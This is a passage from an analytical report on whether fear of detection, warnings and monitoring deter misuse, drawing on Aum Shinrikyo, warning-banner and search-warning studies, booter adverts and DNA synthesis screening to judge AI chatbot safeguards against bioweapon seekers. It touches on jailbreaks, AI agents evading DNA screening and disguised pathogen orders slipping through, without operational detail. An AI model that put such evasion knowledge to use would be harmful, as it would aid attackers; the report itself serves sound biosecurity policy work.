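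The threat of detection had opposite effects within three months. Newspaper coverage led Aum to destroy its best weapons, and the expected raid led it to attack with what was left. CNAS estimates that the hurried sarin was only about half as potent as the batch used in Matsumoto, and believes the attack would have killed more people if Aum had kept its purer stock. It is hard to say what would have happened without the raid, but Aum might have held off in March and attacked later with far more gas.

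Fear of arrest may not always reduce harm, because a person who already has a weapon may use it sooner if he thinks time is running out. This danger should be much smaller when a chatbot company detects someone who is still asking basic questions, since he has nothing to use yet.

CNAS found no sign that the risk of punishment weakened Aum's commitment to these weapons. Fear did change where and how the group worked, which criminologists would call restrictive deterrence at most. Aum still lost more than a year of biological work and much of its arsenal as a result. According to the study's English summary, reprinted in Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, police pressure "can substantially inhibit efforts to develop biological and chemical weapons", even if it does not deter.

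Japan's police were also unusually passive. They barely investigated the cult even after they found an Aum badge at the scene of one of its murders, and no Japanese law banned making poison gas. Bleek writes that the lack of consequences emboldened the cult. A group that had faced quick arrests after its first killings might have behaved differently, so Aum is weak evidence that such groups cannot be deterred. Failure alone did not deter Aum, which carried on even though all its biological attacks failed and its members had repeated accidents with dangerous chemicals.

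Members also found it harder to leave over time. The inner circle of about a dozen people had committed murders together, and each could incriminate the others. They killed people who tried to leave. A safeguard or a police visit would probably have had to come before the first killing to have any chance of deterring these men.

### Why most terrorists use bombs and guns

Aum was exceptionally persistent in pursuing biological weapons. In the 1990s many American officials and academics expected others to follow. Carus cites a news report that Clinton administration officials told senators in 1998 there was a "high degree of likelihood" of a biological attack within ten years. Righetti reports that experts in a survey published by Senator Richard Lugar in 2005 put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in the following five years at 50%. *A review of the question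 of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes similar predictions, made after the Tokyo attack, of a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years.

There are three main explanations for why terrorists have mostly kept to familiar weapons, and they have different implications for AI safeguards.

One possible explanation for the rarity of biological attacks is that terrorists are not interested in them. Bombs already serve their purposes, and some may find using disease as a weapon repugnant. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* refers to a long-standing psychological taboo and suggests that the Tokyo attack weakened it. If lack of interest is the reason, safeguards have hardly anyone to deter, and a year without attacks is no evidence that they work. Better chatbots would not add much danger either, unless they gave people the idea of using biology.

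Another explanation, which Righetti describes as the most common view among specialists, is that few people attempt biological terrorism partly because it is technically hard. If so, there may be people who would choose biology if an AI model made it easier. Safeguards would then matter a great deal, but mostly as technical barriers. They would deter these people only as long as they believed the model would not help them. A widely known jailbreak, or a capable model without safeguards, could renew their interest.

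The remaining explanation is fear of failure. A terrorist may think he could make a biological weapon but prefer a bomb because it is more likely to work. This fits Davis and Jenkins's observation that hardened terrorists dislike operational risk. For such a person, even a safeguard that sometimes fails is another reason to doubt that a biological attack would succeed.

Difficulty and fear of failure are hard to separate, since a harder plan is more likely to fail. It also takes longer, which gives the police more time to discover it. CNAS's rule of thumb is that a conventional bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years. If a plotter ran a 1% risk of discovery on each day of preparation, the total risk would be about 3% for three days of work, 19% for three weeks and 84% for six months. The daily figure is made up, and real risks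 would vary, but the comparison shows why someone who dreads being arrested before he can attack might choose a bomb even if he were a competent biologist.

The cases support difficulty more than the other two explanations. Aum's leaders were interested in biological weapons and were not afraid to fail. They moved from biology to chemistry in 1993 because their biological weapons did not work. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about biological weapons were a trick to make terrorists waste their time. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The anthrax letters also fit this explanation if Ivins sent them, because he was one of the few people who already had that skill.

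Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns. His manifesto recommended biological weapons, anthrax in particular, but Bleek notes that no evidence emerged that he had obtained any. Whether he thought anthrax was beyond him or just too uncertain, a chatbot that offered patient expert help might have changed his mind.

But Carus found only 27 confirmed cases of terrorist involvement in a century when terrorism was common, and nearly half of those were threats or hoaxes. Most terrorists seem never to have looked into biology closely enough to be put off by its difficulty. Righetti's own model assumes that well under one capable person in a million would try in a given year. The most likely explanation is that most terrorists are uninterested in biology and difficulty stops most of the rest. Fear of failure probably deters some undecided people, but no case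 clearly shows this.

### The people missing from the record

Every case in this history involves someone who went far enough to attract attention. Carus could not have found people who considered an attack but dropped the idea for fear of prison, because they left no evidence.

Police files on people caught attempting biological attacks cannot show how many others were deterred. Suppose that in one country 100 people consider an attack, fear of arrest puts off 80 of them, and the police catch 10 of the 20 who go ahead. In a second country, only 20 people consider an attack, nobody is put off, and the police again catch 10. A researcher in either country would have ten files to read, all about people who were not deterred. She might conclude that deterrence does not work, which would be badly wrong in the first country, where it stopped 80 people.

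Carus's figures show signs of this problem. Of the 43 confirmed cases that went beyond threats and hoaxes, 33 involved someone who had acquired an agent. That share is probably so high because interest alone seldom comes to light, not because about three quarters of the people who become interested in biological weapons manage to acquire an agent. The ten people and groups in the "interest only" row come closest to a sample of people who stopped, but lack of skill or an early arrest could explain why they stopped just as well as fear could.

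The record also misses people who succeeded without anyone noticing, such as a poisoner whose victim appears to have died of an illness. Carus says that virtually all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret, often because the plan depends on people believing that the outbreak is natural. Even the Rajneeshees' attack, which sickened hundreds of people, had no published official account until 1997. The missing poisoners were not deterred either, but they were probably more careful than the ones who were caught, so the known cases make attackers in general look more reckless than they are.

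For ordinary crime, criminologists get around the missing record by changing the policing and counting the crimes that follow, as they did in Minneapolis. Biological attacks are too rare for this. The survey's 21 confirmed uses of an agent come to about two per decade. If that were the true rate and nothing changed, about 41% of decades would have one use or none by chance. A policy that halved the number of attacks would therefore be almost impossible to detect this way. The true rate has probably not been constant either. Carus dates 153 of the 180 cases to the 1990s, most of them hoaxes, and he revised his view of the trend as he found more cases.

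Cases like Aum's are more informative because they show how the same people behaved before and after a scare. The cult shut down its work when it feared a raid and resumed it when the danger seemed to have passed. This is fairly good evidence that fear delayed and disrupted the programme, but it doesn't show how many other groups never started one.

### Whom deterrence could reach

AI safeguards are most likely to deter poisoners with a private motive. These people want to escape blame, and many chose biology because they thought nobody would notice. A visible warning that the AI company keeps records might be enough to stop some of them. But their crimes usually threaten one or a few people, so deterring them does little to reduce the risk of an epidemic.

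Safeguards could also deter a novice who is curious, angry and undecided, especially if he believes he needs a chatbot to succeed. He matters more than the poisoner if his plan involves something contagious. There is no well-documented case of an AI safeguard deterring someone like him, but we would expect none whether such people are common or almost nonexistent.

Fear of getting caught is likely to deter insiders more than refusals do, since they already have the knowledge and have a great deal to lose. Most of that fear has to come from their employers and the authorities. A chatbot company would add to it only if the insider needed its model for part of the work.

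Organised groups are harder to deter. Aum's example suggests that a determined leadership will treat the threat of detection as a practical problem and work around it, though doing so takes considerable resources. A safeguard might still frighten a hired scientist or a sympathiser with access to a laboratory, and Endo depended on such a person for his anthrax. A chatbot company's threats can do almost nothing to deter governments, or the few people who want to kill most of humanity and no longer care what happens to themselves. If they can be stopped at all, it will be because the model does not help them or because someone catches them in time.

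## Do warnings and visible monitoring change what people do online?

Biological attacks are too rare to study by experiment, but people make millions of searches for illegal images every month, and hackers constantly break into computers. Researchers have shown some of these people a warning and recorded what they did next. These studies are the closest tested comparison to an AI safeguard. The person sits alone at a screen and feels anonymous, an attempt takes only a click or a line of text, and the chance of arrest for any one attempt is low. The former biology student would be in much the same position if a chatbot displayed a notice that its developer monitors conversations for misuse.

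A large flaw in this comparison is that most people in these studies probably acted casually or on impulse, whereas an attack with a pathogen takes months of planning.

### Hackers who saw a banner

Some of the earliest experiments used honeypots, which are decoy computers that researchers leave open to attack. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) describes decoys at a large American university that rejected an intruder's passwords a certain number of times and then let the intruder in. About half then displayed a banner that prohibited unauthorised use and warned that the university monitored the system and might give evidence of a crime to the police. The other decoys displayed no banner.

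In the first experiment, in the spring of 2011, intruders got into 86 decoys, of which 42 had the banner. Intruders who saw it were no more likely to leave within five seconds and came back just as often, but their visits were shorter. A second experiment with 502 decoys produced the same pattern. The banner shortened repeat visits less on computers with a lot of bandwidth. Hackers probably value these computers more because they can use them to attack others, so this result fits the idea that a threat matters less to someone with more to gain.

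In 2013, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues tested a shorter banner, which said only that the system was under continuous surveillance (*The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, 2015). They randomly assigned 660 decoy computers to display the banner, run surveillance software, do both or do neither. Intruders visited each computer about 4.5 times whether or not it had a banner, according to START's *Surveillance banners reduce severity, not number, of hacking incidents*. The banner made no significant difference to whether they typed any commands on their first visit. But among intruders who stayed longer than 50 seconds, those who had seen the banner were 8% less likely to type any commands, which they would need to do to steal or damage much.

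A possible selection effect weakens the evidence from that 8%. If the banner scared some intruders away within 50 seconds, those who stayed were not a random sample, and comparing them with the unwarned intruders loses much of the benefit of randomisation. Wilson and colleagues claimed only "modest support" for restrictive deterrence.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime-prevention programmes, rates warning banners "Ineffective". Its evidence also includes a 2017 experiment by Testa and colleagues, in which the longer warning had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the system or changed file permissions. Like the second experiment by Maimon and colleagues, this one involved 502 decoys, so the two probably used the same intrusions and should not count as separate failures.

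The rating is fair if a banner is meant to make hackers leave, but shorter visits could still matter for biological misuse. A data thief may need only a minute, but Redwood Research assumes that a would-be bioterrorist needs hundreds of requests, so a warning that made him ask fewer questions in each session could slow him down. The warning would not help much if he came back the next day, as the hackers did.

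These experiments may also understate how much warnings affect people. Testa's decoys rejected between 150 and 200 password attempts before letting anyone in, which suggests that many intruders were using automated tools that a warning would not deter. The researchers counted computers and visits, so they could not tell how many people were involved. Everyone who saw a banner had also already committed a crime by breaking in, whereas a chatbot can display its warning before the first question.

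### A warning before the click

Warnings have worked better on people who had not yet done anything. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, built a fake website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, which they used as a legal stand-in for images of child sexual abuse. They randomly assigned the 419 people who tried to visit it to five groups. One group went straight to the landing page, while each of the others first saw a different warning: that such material could harm the viewer, that it could harm the people in it, that the police can trace IP addresses, or that it might be illegal.

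Of the people who saw no warning, 27% turned back, compared with 38% to 52% in the four warned groups. The warnings about illegality and tracing worked best. The odds ratios that Prichard and colleagues report (2.99 and 2.64) imply that about 52% and 49% of those groups turned back. The illegality warning therefore stopped about 25 of every 100 visitors, or roughly a third of the 73 who would otherwise have continued. The lowest figure, 38%, came from one of the two groups warned about harm. These two groups had only 65 and 74 people, so chance could explain the gap between 38% and 27%.

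The messages about the law and the police did best, which looks like good evidence for deterrence by punishment, but a later trial complicates that reading. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on 474 men aged 18 to 30. About three quarters of those who saw no message tried to enter the site, compared with 35% to 47% of those who saw one. A deterrent message with a picture had the largest effect (odds ratio 5.02), but the effect of a plain therapeutic message was nearly as large (4.06). The therapeutic message gave men no new reason to fear arrest, unless it made them realise that someone had noticed what they were looking for.

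Some of the effect may come from the delay, since any message adds a page and a moment to reconsider, which the unwarned visitors did not get. Neither trial included a page with only a button to continue, so it is hard to say how much effect the delay has by itself. In the 2021 trial, the gap between the weakest and strongest messages suggests that the wording matters too. The distinction is useful to AI developers because a pause is easy to add and doesn't depend on users believing they are monitored.

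Both trials measured a single click on one website, and neither followed the visitors who left. They also used stand-in material. Someone who thinks the pornography he is looking for is lawful learns something important from a warning that it may not be, but a person planning to spread a disease already knows that doing so is a crime.

### Millions of searches

Search engines and pornography sites can study people who are looking for the illegal material itself. Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, found from Google, Bing and Yandex data that searches for child sexual abuse material had fallen by 67% in a year. This effect is much larger than any in the honeypot trials.

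Steel credits the 67% fall in searches to Google and Microsoft blocking results, and the timing supports this. According to The Independent, searches began to drop sharply in July 2013, but Google did not launch its warning until that November. People who keep getting no results have a reason to stop searching even if they are not afraid. The closest equivalent for AI is a model that reliably refuses, which discourages people by blocking them. Fear could still have played a part, because Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance appeared in June 2013, a month before the drop. Steel also warned that people were still using unfiltered search engines in countries such as Russia, so the 67% measures the change in searches he could see rather than any change in demand.

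From early 2021, a later project showed a warning page to anyone in the United Kingdom who searched Pornhub for any of a list of terms associated with child abuse. In March 2022 the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, added a chatbot it had built called reThink, which offered to put users in touch with an anonymous helpline. The chatbot used scripted replies, not generative AI. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) evaluated the project for the foundation in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*.

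| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered the warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Reworded warning, chatbot switched off | 0.088% |

The share fell by about a fifth after the chatbot launched and rose by about 9% when it was switched off. Scanlan and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot worked. The evidence is suggestive, but the months compared are a year apart, and the site had changed its warning text twice in the two months before July 2023. The evaluators also had no data from before the first warning appeared, so they could not measure the warning's effect.

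The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs the helpline, makes a stronger claim. Smith (2024) writes in *Chatbots and warning messages* that one message was enough to stop illegal searches in 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning. That figure is the share of those sessions that triggered exactly one warning. Some of those users would have made only one such search anyway, perhaps because they typed an ambiguous word or got bored. In Prichard's 2021 trial, 27% of people turned back without seeing any warning, and the reThink data contain no comparable figure to subtract from the 82%. The site also tracked sessions with browser cookies, so someone who switched devices or used a private window would appear as a new user.

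The data are more convincing about people who did not stop. Scanlan and colleagues identified roughly 5,600 sessions, out of about 2.18 million with at least one warning, in which the warnings seemed to make no difference. In sessions with eight or more warnings, the share of forbidden searches was no smaller at the end than at the beginning.

The warning did frighten some people. The helpline identified 68 calls and chats that the project had probably prompted, and several came from people who panicked after a single warning and worried that they were on a watch list or would go to jail. Others called for technical support because they wanted the warning removed. One message had made the frightened callers think punishment was much more likely. But these callers were a tiny, self-selected fraction of the people who saw the warning, and some insisted that they had never made such a search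 before.

The effect of reThink also faded, most noticeably after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that people who kept seeing the same page stopped paying attention to it. An AI developer that attaches a warning to every question about biology should expect the warning's effect to fade too.

In 2026 Google published the largest recent test of a warning. Its search engine displays a box above the results when someone appears to be looking for child sexual abuse material, which happened about 20 million times a month in late 2024. On 12 February 2025 Google changed the box in several countries. The old version mostly explained how to report illegal material, while the new one emphasised the consequences for the searcher and offered confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly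 700,000 search sessions in nine of these countries with about 370,000 in five European countries that had no box. It measured whether people searched for such material again in the same session.

The new box reduced repeat searches by 3.8 percentage points compared with what would have happened under the old one, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 5.0. Using only the European countries raised the estimate to 5.6 points. People clicked a help link in only 0.73% of sessions.

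Those 3.8 points measure the gain from improving the wording of a box that Google had already displayed for more than a decade, not the effect of a warning compared with no warning. That makes even a small gain fairly impressive. The design is weaker than a randomised trial. Google had only about three weeks of data from before the change, and in March 2025 many people in Denmark searched for news of a former politician's arrest, which distorted the comparison for a while. The researchers abandoned a third version of the analysis, which compared speakers of different languages within the same countries, because it failed a basic check. Several of the researchers work for Google, and the company has not released the data.

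The more serious limitation is that Umbach and colleagues saw only one session on one search engine. They acknowledge that someone who gave up for good would look the same in the records as someone who closed Google and opened Tor, a browser that hides its user's location. AI developers likewise can't tell whether a user who stops asking has given up or gone elsewhere.

### Police adverts

Police can use adverts to warn people before they attempt a crime. From late 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show warnings to young people in the UK who searched for "booters". These websites charge $10 to $20 a month to flood a victim's internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. The adverts explained that such attacks are illegal.

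In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues grouped attacks by the victim's country, assuming that attackers mostly choose victims in their own. Attacks had grown in both Britain and the United States during 2017. While the adverts ran, growth sped up in the United States, where the slope of the trend line rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Growth stopped in Britain, where the slope fell from 3.2 to −0.1, but resumed a few months after the campaign ended.

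This is the most encouraging result for a developer that wants to deter people before their first request, because the adverts seem to have kept new users away. However, the evidence comes from one campaign in one country, and the adverts were not randomly assigned. Just before they began, a British court also sentenced a 19-year-old for offences linked to a large booter. British attacks were about 20% below the expected level for the next three weeks, although the sentencing cannot easily explain a flat trend that lasted until August. Attacks later spiked and began to grow again, so Collier and colleagues are generous in calling the reduction "lasting".

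Collier and colleagues also doubt that the adverts worked by making people afraid. They think the adverts corrected many booter users' belief that the attacks did little harm and were practically legal. Attacks rise during school holidays, which suggests that many of the attackers were teenagers. A teenager who wants to knock a rival out of a video game may not realise that this is a crime. The biology student already knows that bioterrorism is illegal, so an advert telling him so would achieve nothing. An advert telling him that AI companies report people to the police might deter him, but this campaign did not test anything like that.

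News of punishment had less effect. Collier and colleagues found that publicised court cases had no consistent influence on the number of attacks, which fits Nagin's view that the severity of punishment deters people less than the chance of getting caught. Closing booters worked better for a time. After the FBI arrested three operators and seized 15 web addresses in December 2018, attacks stayed about a third below the expected level for ten weeks. Some of this drop was due to deterrence, and some to customers being unable to find a working site.

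*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and Kristoff, 2025) studied a larger international operation that began in December 2022, in which police closed many booters and used deceptive websites to influence potential customers. The first wave of closures reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but the second had little effect. The reduction lasted about six weeks at most, which shows how quickly customers returned. Because the operation combined technical disruption with psychological pressure, its results cannot show what the pressure achieved alone. A biological plot could easily continue for longer than six weeks, so such a brief period of caution might not stop it.

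### People doing nothing wrong

Monitoring that deters criminals can also lead other people to avoid lawful activity, such as writing a student essay, because they think someone is watching and might misunderstand. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied whether Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance deterred people from reading about terrorism on Wikipedia. He chose 48 terrorism-related articles using keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security had compiled for monitoring social media. He then compared their monthly views before and after June 2013, when newspapers published the disclosures. Views had been rising, but they dropped that June and then continued to fall. The monthly average was about 20% lower after the disclosures than before.

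Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller change in Google searches. They asked people to rate several hundred search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the US government, then compared searches for those terms in several countries before and after June 2013. Searches for the terms rated riskiest fell by a few per cent.

One objection to both studies is that interest in terrorism depends on the news. A war or an attack sends people to Wikipedia for a few weeks, and readership falls when the story ends. Penney's data included a large spike in views of the article on Hamas during the fighting in Gaza in November 2012, and he left that article out of part of his analysis. He also checked other groups of articles and did not find the same change, so a general decline in Wikipedia use is a less likely explanation. But interest in terrorism could still have started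 to fall at about the same time by coincidence.

Marthews and Tucker compared more terms and more countries, which helps with that problem. But Google publishes an index of relative popularity rather than the number of searches, and some people may have moved to search engines that promised more privacy. Neither study followed individuals, so if 100 fewer people read about car bombs, the figures cannot show whether all 100 were just curious, which would be a pure loss, or whether one was a bomber, which would mean there was some deterrence.

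But almost everyone who reads about terrorism is harmless, so most of those who stopped must have been harmless too. The same applies to biology. To use invented figures, suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot legitimate questions about viruses, and 20 others want to make a weapon. If a warning puts off 2% of the first group and half of the second, it will deter 2,000 harmless people and 10 dangerous ones. Many people would accept that trade to stop ten potential bioterrorists, but they might not if the ten were never likely to succeed and some of the 2,000 were working on vaccines.

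A developer can alarm fewer innocent people by showing the warning only when a request looks suspicious, but some will still see it. Google's warning box also appears to people looking for news about abuse cases, and one reThink user typed that he had searched for a forbidden word by accident and asked how to get rid of the message. Snowden's disclosures were a far broader threat than a warning on one website, because people learned that the government might be watching everything they did online. A chatbot company's announcement that it monitors all conversations is closer to those disclosures than to a warning on one website.

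### Casual offenders and planned attacks

Warnings seem to work best on people who have barely begun. Umbach and colleagues cite a 2020s review of digital measures against child abuse material, which found few relevant studies but concluded that these measures can be especially effective with people in the early stages of exploration. The hackers, who were already inside the computer, mostly stayed, and the most persistent Pornhub users ignored repeated warnings.

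Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for something dangerous about pathogens: 990 are bored, curious or showing off, and ten have a serious plan. A warning that puts off half of the first group and nobody in the second would reduce dangerous requests by 49.5%. All ten serious people would remain, though the developer could present the reduction as a success. The warning would make those ten easier to find, because reviewers would have 505 people to investigate instead of 1,000. But to reduce the danger directly, it would have to affect at least some of the ten, and no study of casual offenders can show that it would.

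An impulsive offender also gives up little by stopping. Most Pornhub users who saw the warning went on to watch legal videos, a substitute that was one click away. Someone who is just curious about pathogens can likewise read a history of biological warfare. A person who wants to kill thousands of people has no lawful substitute, and he will probably still be angry the next day. A warning that affects people for one browsing session could therefore prevent an impulsive search but only delay his next question.

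Some differences favour deterrence. The police receive far more reports about child abuse images than they can investigate, while a credible report of someone trying to make a biological weapon should get immediate attention. If the student understands this, a warning about monitoring should frighten him more than it frightened the people in these studies. He also has to stay determined for months, rather than the few minutes a booter customer needs, and each session gives him another chance to lose his nerve.

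None of these experiments tested warnings on people asking a generative AI model for dangerous help, but developers could run one that does. When a classifier blocks a biological request, the company could randomly show the user a plain refusal, a notice that staff may review the conversation, or a notice that the company reports serious threats to the police. It could then count how many users try again that day and over the following month, and how many legitimate biologists stop using the model. Umbach and colleagues recommend randomised trials of this kind for search engines. A trial would show whether the wording matters and how many lawful users the notices drive away, but it would probably include too few people with serious plans to measure the effect on them.

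## Have controls on dual-use materials deterred anyone?

For decades governments have restricted who may buy germs, bomb ingredients and chemicals for making illegal drugs. Someone who tries to get around these rules usually has a plan, so the controls reach a more serious group than on-screen warnings do, which mostly reach people acting on impulse. Deterrence is hard to measure here because the controls also keep materials out of people's hands, so misuse can fall even if nobody is discouraged.

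Records of refused purchases would help show whether a control blocks buyers or deters them from trying. Suppose 100 people a year buy a chemical to make bombs, and a new rule cuts that to 20. If shops turn away 80 people, the rule is working as a technical barrier. If shops turn away nobody, the other 80 never tried to buy from them, so they either gave up or found another source. Hardly any of the agencies and companies that run these controls publish the number of refusals.

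### Screening DNA orders

Anyone who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company that will make it and mail it to them. Most customers are ordinary laboratories, but the service could also supply parts of a dangerous virus to someone who couldn't obtain the virus itself. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

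RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) describes synthesis screening as two checks. The synthesis company compares the ordered sequence with databases of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff review any close match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for their work. These checks are much like an AI developer's combination of a classifier and an identity check, and they have the same weakness, because a customer refused by one company can try another.

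There are many other suppliers to try. RAND cites a map of 1,000 suppliers in 81 countries, of which 69 are known to screen and 16 do not. Little is known about the practices of the rest. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, promise to screen. The group has long claimed about 80% of the world market, but that figure dates from 2009 and nobody has verified it. Five large member companies probably account for 45% to 50% of the market by revenue. So most DNA may well come from companies that screen even if most companies don't, but a person trying to avoid screening needs only one that doesn't.

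Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the system in October 2023 by ordering lightly disguised pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. According to ACSH, an American group that writes about science for the public, 36 of 38 providers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. Only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt wrote that his laboratory found buying such pieces "surprisingly easy", even from companies that check their orders. The researchers concluded that nearly all the screening then in use failed to reject such orders, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC), which quotes them.

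The test measured only how well screening blocked orders from people who knew how to disguise them. It could not measure how many people had already decided against placing an order. If screening did deter anyone in 2023, it was largely because they believed it worked better than it did.

Screening software has improved since then, but so have the tools for evading it. RAND describes a study in which researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, and screening programs missed many of the results until developers patched the software. Chan and colleagues report that in one set of tests, every AI agent beat the median human expert at tasks that included evading screening. Lacking the skill to disguise an order may therefore be less of an obstacle than it was in 2023, unless the AI model refuses to help.

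### The missing count of suspicious orders

Synthesis companies reject few orders, and there is no public figure for how many came from someone who meant harm. Providers told RAND that outside the consortium they had no established way to report a worrying order. They had contacts in Britain and the United States but knew of none for the EU, and they did not know what the authorities did with reports. RAND interviewed a small, selected group, so other companies may do better. Still, a European buyer with bad intentions seems to have run little risk that a refused order would lead the police to investigate him.

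In the interviews, some providers worried that screening would drive customers to illegal suppliers or to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Others had seen no harm to their business, though those with a large and changing customer base said they would not notice a minor effect. The loss of a handful of customers planning a weapon would certainly be too small to notice.

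Companies could learn more from orders that customers abandon. When staff ask for an explanation of a flagged order, some customers never reply. Most of them are probably impatient scientists, since some providers say that users with tight deadlines will switch to a competitor. If companies recorded these cases and compared them, they could find out whether the same person tried to order the same sequence elsewhere, which would distinguish some of the customers who gave up from those who went to another company. They would still not know about anyone who had heard about screening and never ordered.

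Without such data, the case for deterrence rests on assumptions. RAND estimates that the EU's net benefits from screening would be €193 million a year under voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion if only publicly funded researchers had to use screened suppliers, and about €4.6 billion if screening were mandatory. It attributes part of this increase to deterrence. In the model, attackers try repeatedly to evade screening, and near-universal coverage helps by removing easy opportunities and forcing determined people to try more often. This is a reasonable account of how deterrence by denial might work, but it is not based on any observed case of an attacker giving up.

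Sentinel Bio, a funder that wants wider screening, paid for part of RAND's study. Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out Sentinel's goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want "strategic ambiguity", enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which companies might let an order through.

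Strategic ambiguity would work purely by deterrence, because it changes only what the attacker knows. RAND estimates that around 150 companies in the EU make custom DNA or RNA. If 80% of them screened well, 30 would not. Someone who knew which 30 could safely order from one of them, but someone who didn't know would have an 80% chance of choosing a company that screens well, and might not get a second try if it reported him. Davis and Jenkins made the same distinction between defences with open doors and defences that fail at random. The ambiguity lasts only until somebody finds a lax supplier and tells others.

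### What the law requires

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A policy of 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United Kingdom | Guidance from 2024, with a law under discussion | Nobody |
| European Union | A proposed regulation from December 2025 | Nobody yet; it would cover suppliers and professional users across the EU |

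The US government first published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). An executive order later made screening a condition of federal funding, and another reversed this in mid-2025.

The new policy is stricter than its predecessors. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that suppliers used to vouch for themselves, whereas now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, will set standards and verify the screening systems. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the main requirements. Suppliers must check all but the shortest orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening systems will also report flagged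 orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The harshest penalties are for recipients of federal money, who can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. This gives universities a strong reason to watch what their staff order, which might worry an insider. The loss of funding doesn't threaten the former biology student working at home, who has no grant. He is more likely to care about the reports to the FBI and the eight years of records, but the policy doesn't require anyone to screen private customers. NTI notes that companies with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, while those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to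 bear the cost.

Esvelt thinks the policy will make misuse harder and hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is more doubtful. She points out that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move to verification but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to carry it out.

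Congress is considering two bills on nucleic acid synthesis screening, and NTI wants it to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of DNA companies, signed an open letter calling for a legal duty to screen (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). This duty would put another barrier behind the AI companies' own safeguards.

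The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* says only that safeguards on supply and use "could lower the risk of misuse". In a written answer in February 2026, a minister called the guidance voluntary (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). By August, ministers were considering a law that would require laboratories to verify that their customers are legitimate and report red flags to the authorities (Bloomberg, in The Star, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, 2026). The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. RAND notes that the proposal presents screening partly as a way to deter misuse.

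It is too early to look for results from these measures. The American policy will apply to some customers and not others, so researchers could compare the two groups, but only if suppliers start counting suspicious orders before October 2027.

### The man who ordered plague

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to scientists. He used the letterhead of a made-up laboratory, and the collection sent him three vials. Its staff became suspicious when he telephoned to complain that the delivery was slow. The police found the vials unopened in his car. Owning plague bacteria was not in itself a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud, and he received probation.

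Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on a list of dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. From 1997, a laboratory had to register with the government before sending or receiving one. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended registration to laboratories that merely keep these agents, required background checks on anyone with access to them, and made unregistered possession a crime.

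A few years before Harris, Aum Shinrikyo avoided an American culture collection because it feared leaving a paper trail, although the formal rules hardly existed yet. Harris's experience suggests that the checks were weaker than the cult feared.

Purchases like Harris's seem to have stopped after 1997, which is encouraging, but they were never common. If one had come to light every ten years on average before the rules, there would be about a 6% chance of a 29-year gap even if the rules had no effect. If the average was one every 20 years, the chance rises to about 23%. And even if the rules did end such purchases, it is hard to tell whether they deterred buyers or blocked them. Someone like Harris might not order because he fears the FBI, or he might order and be refused. A public count of refusals by culture collections would help to settle this, but there isn't one.

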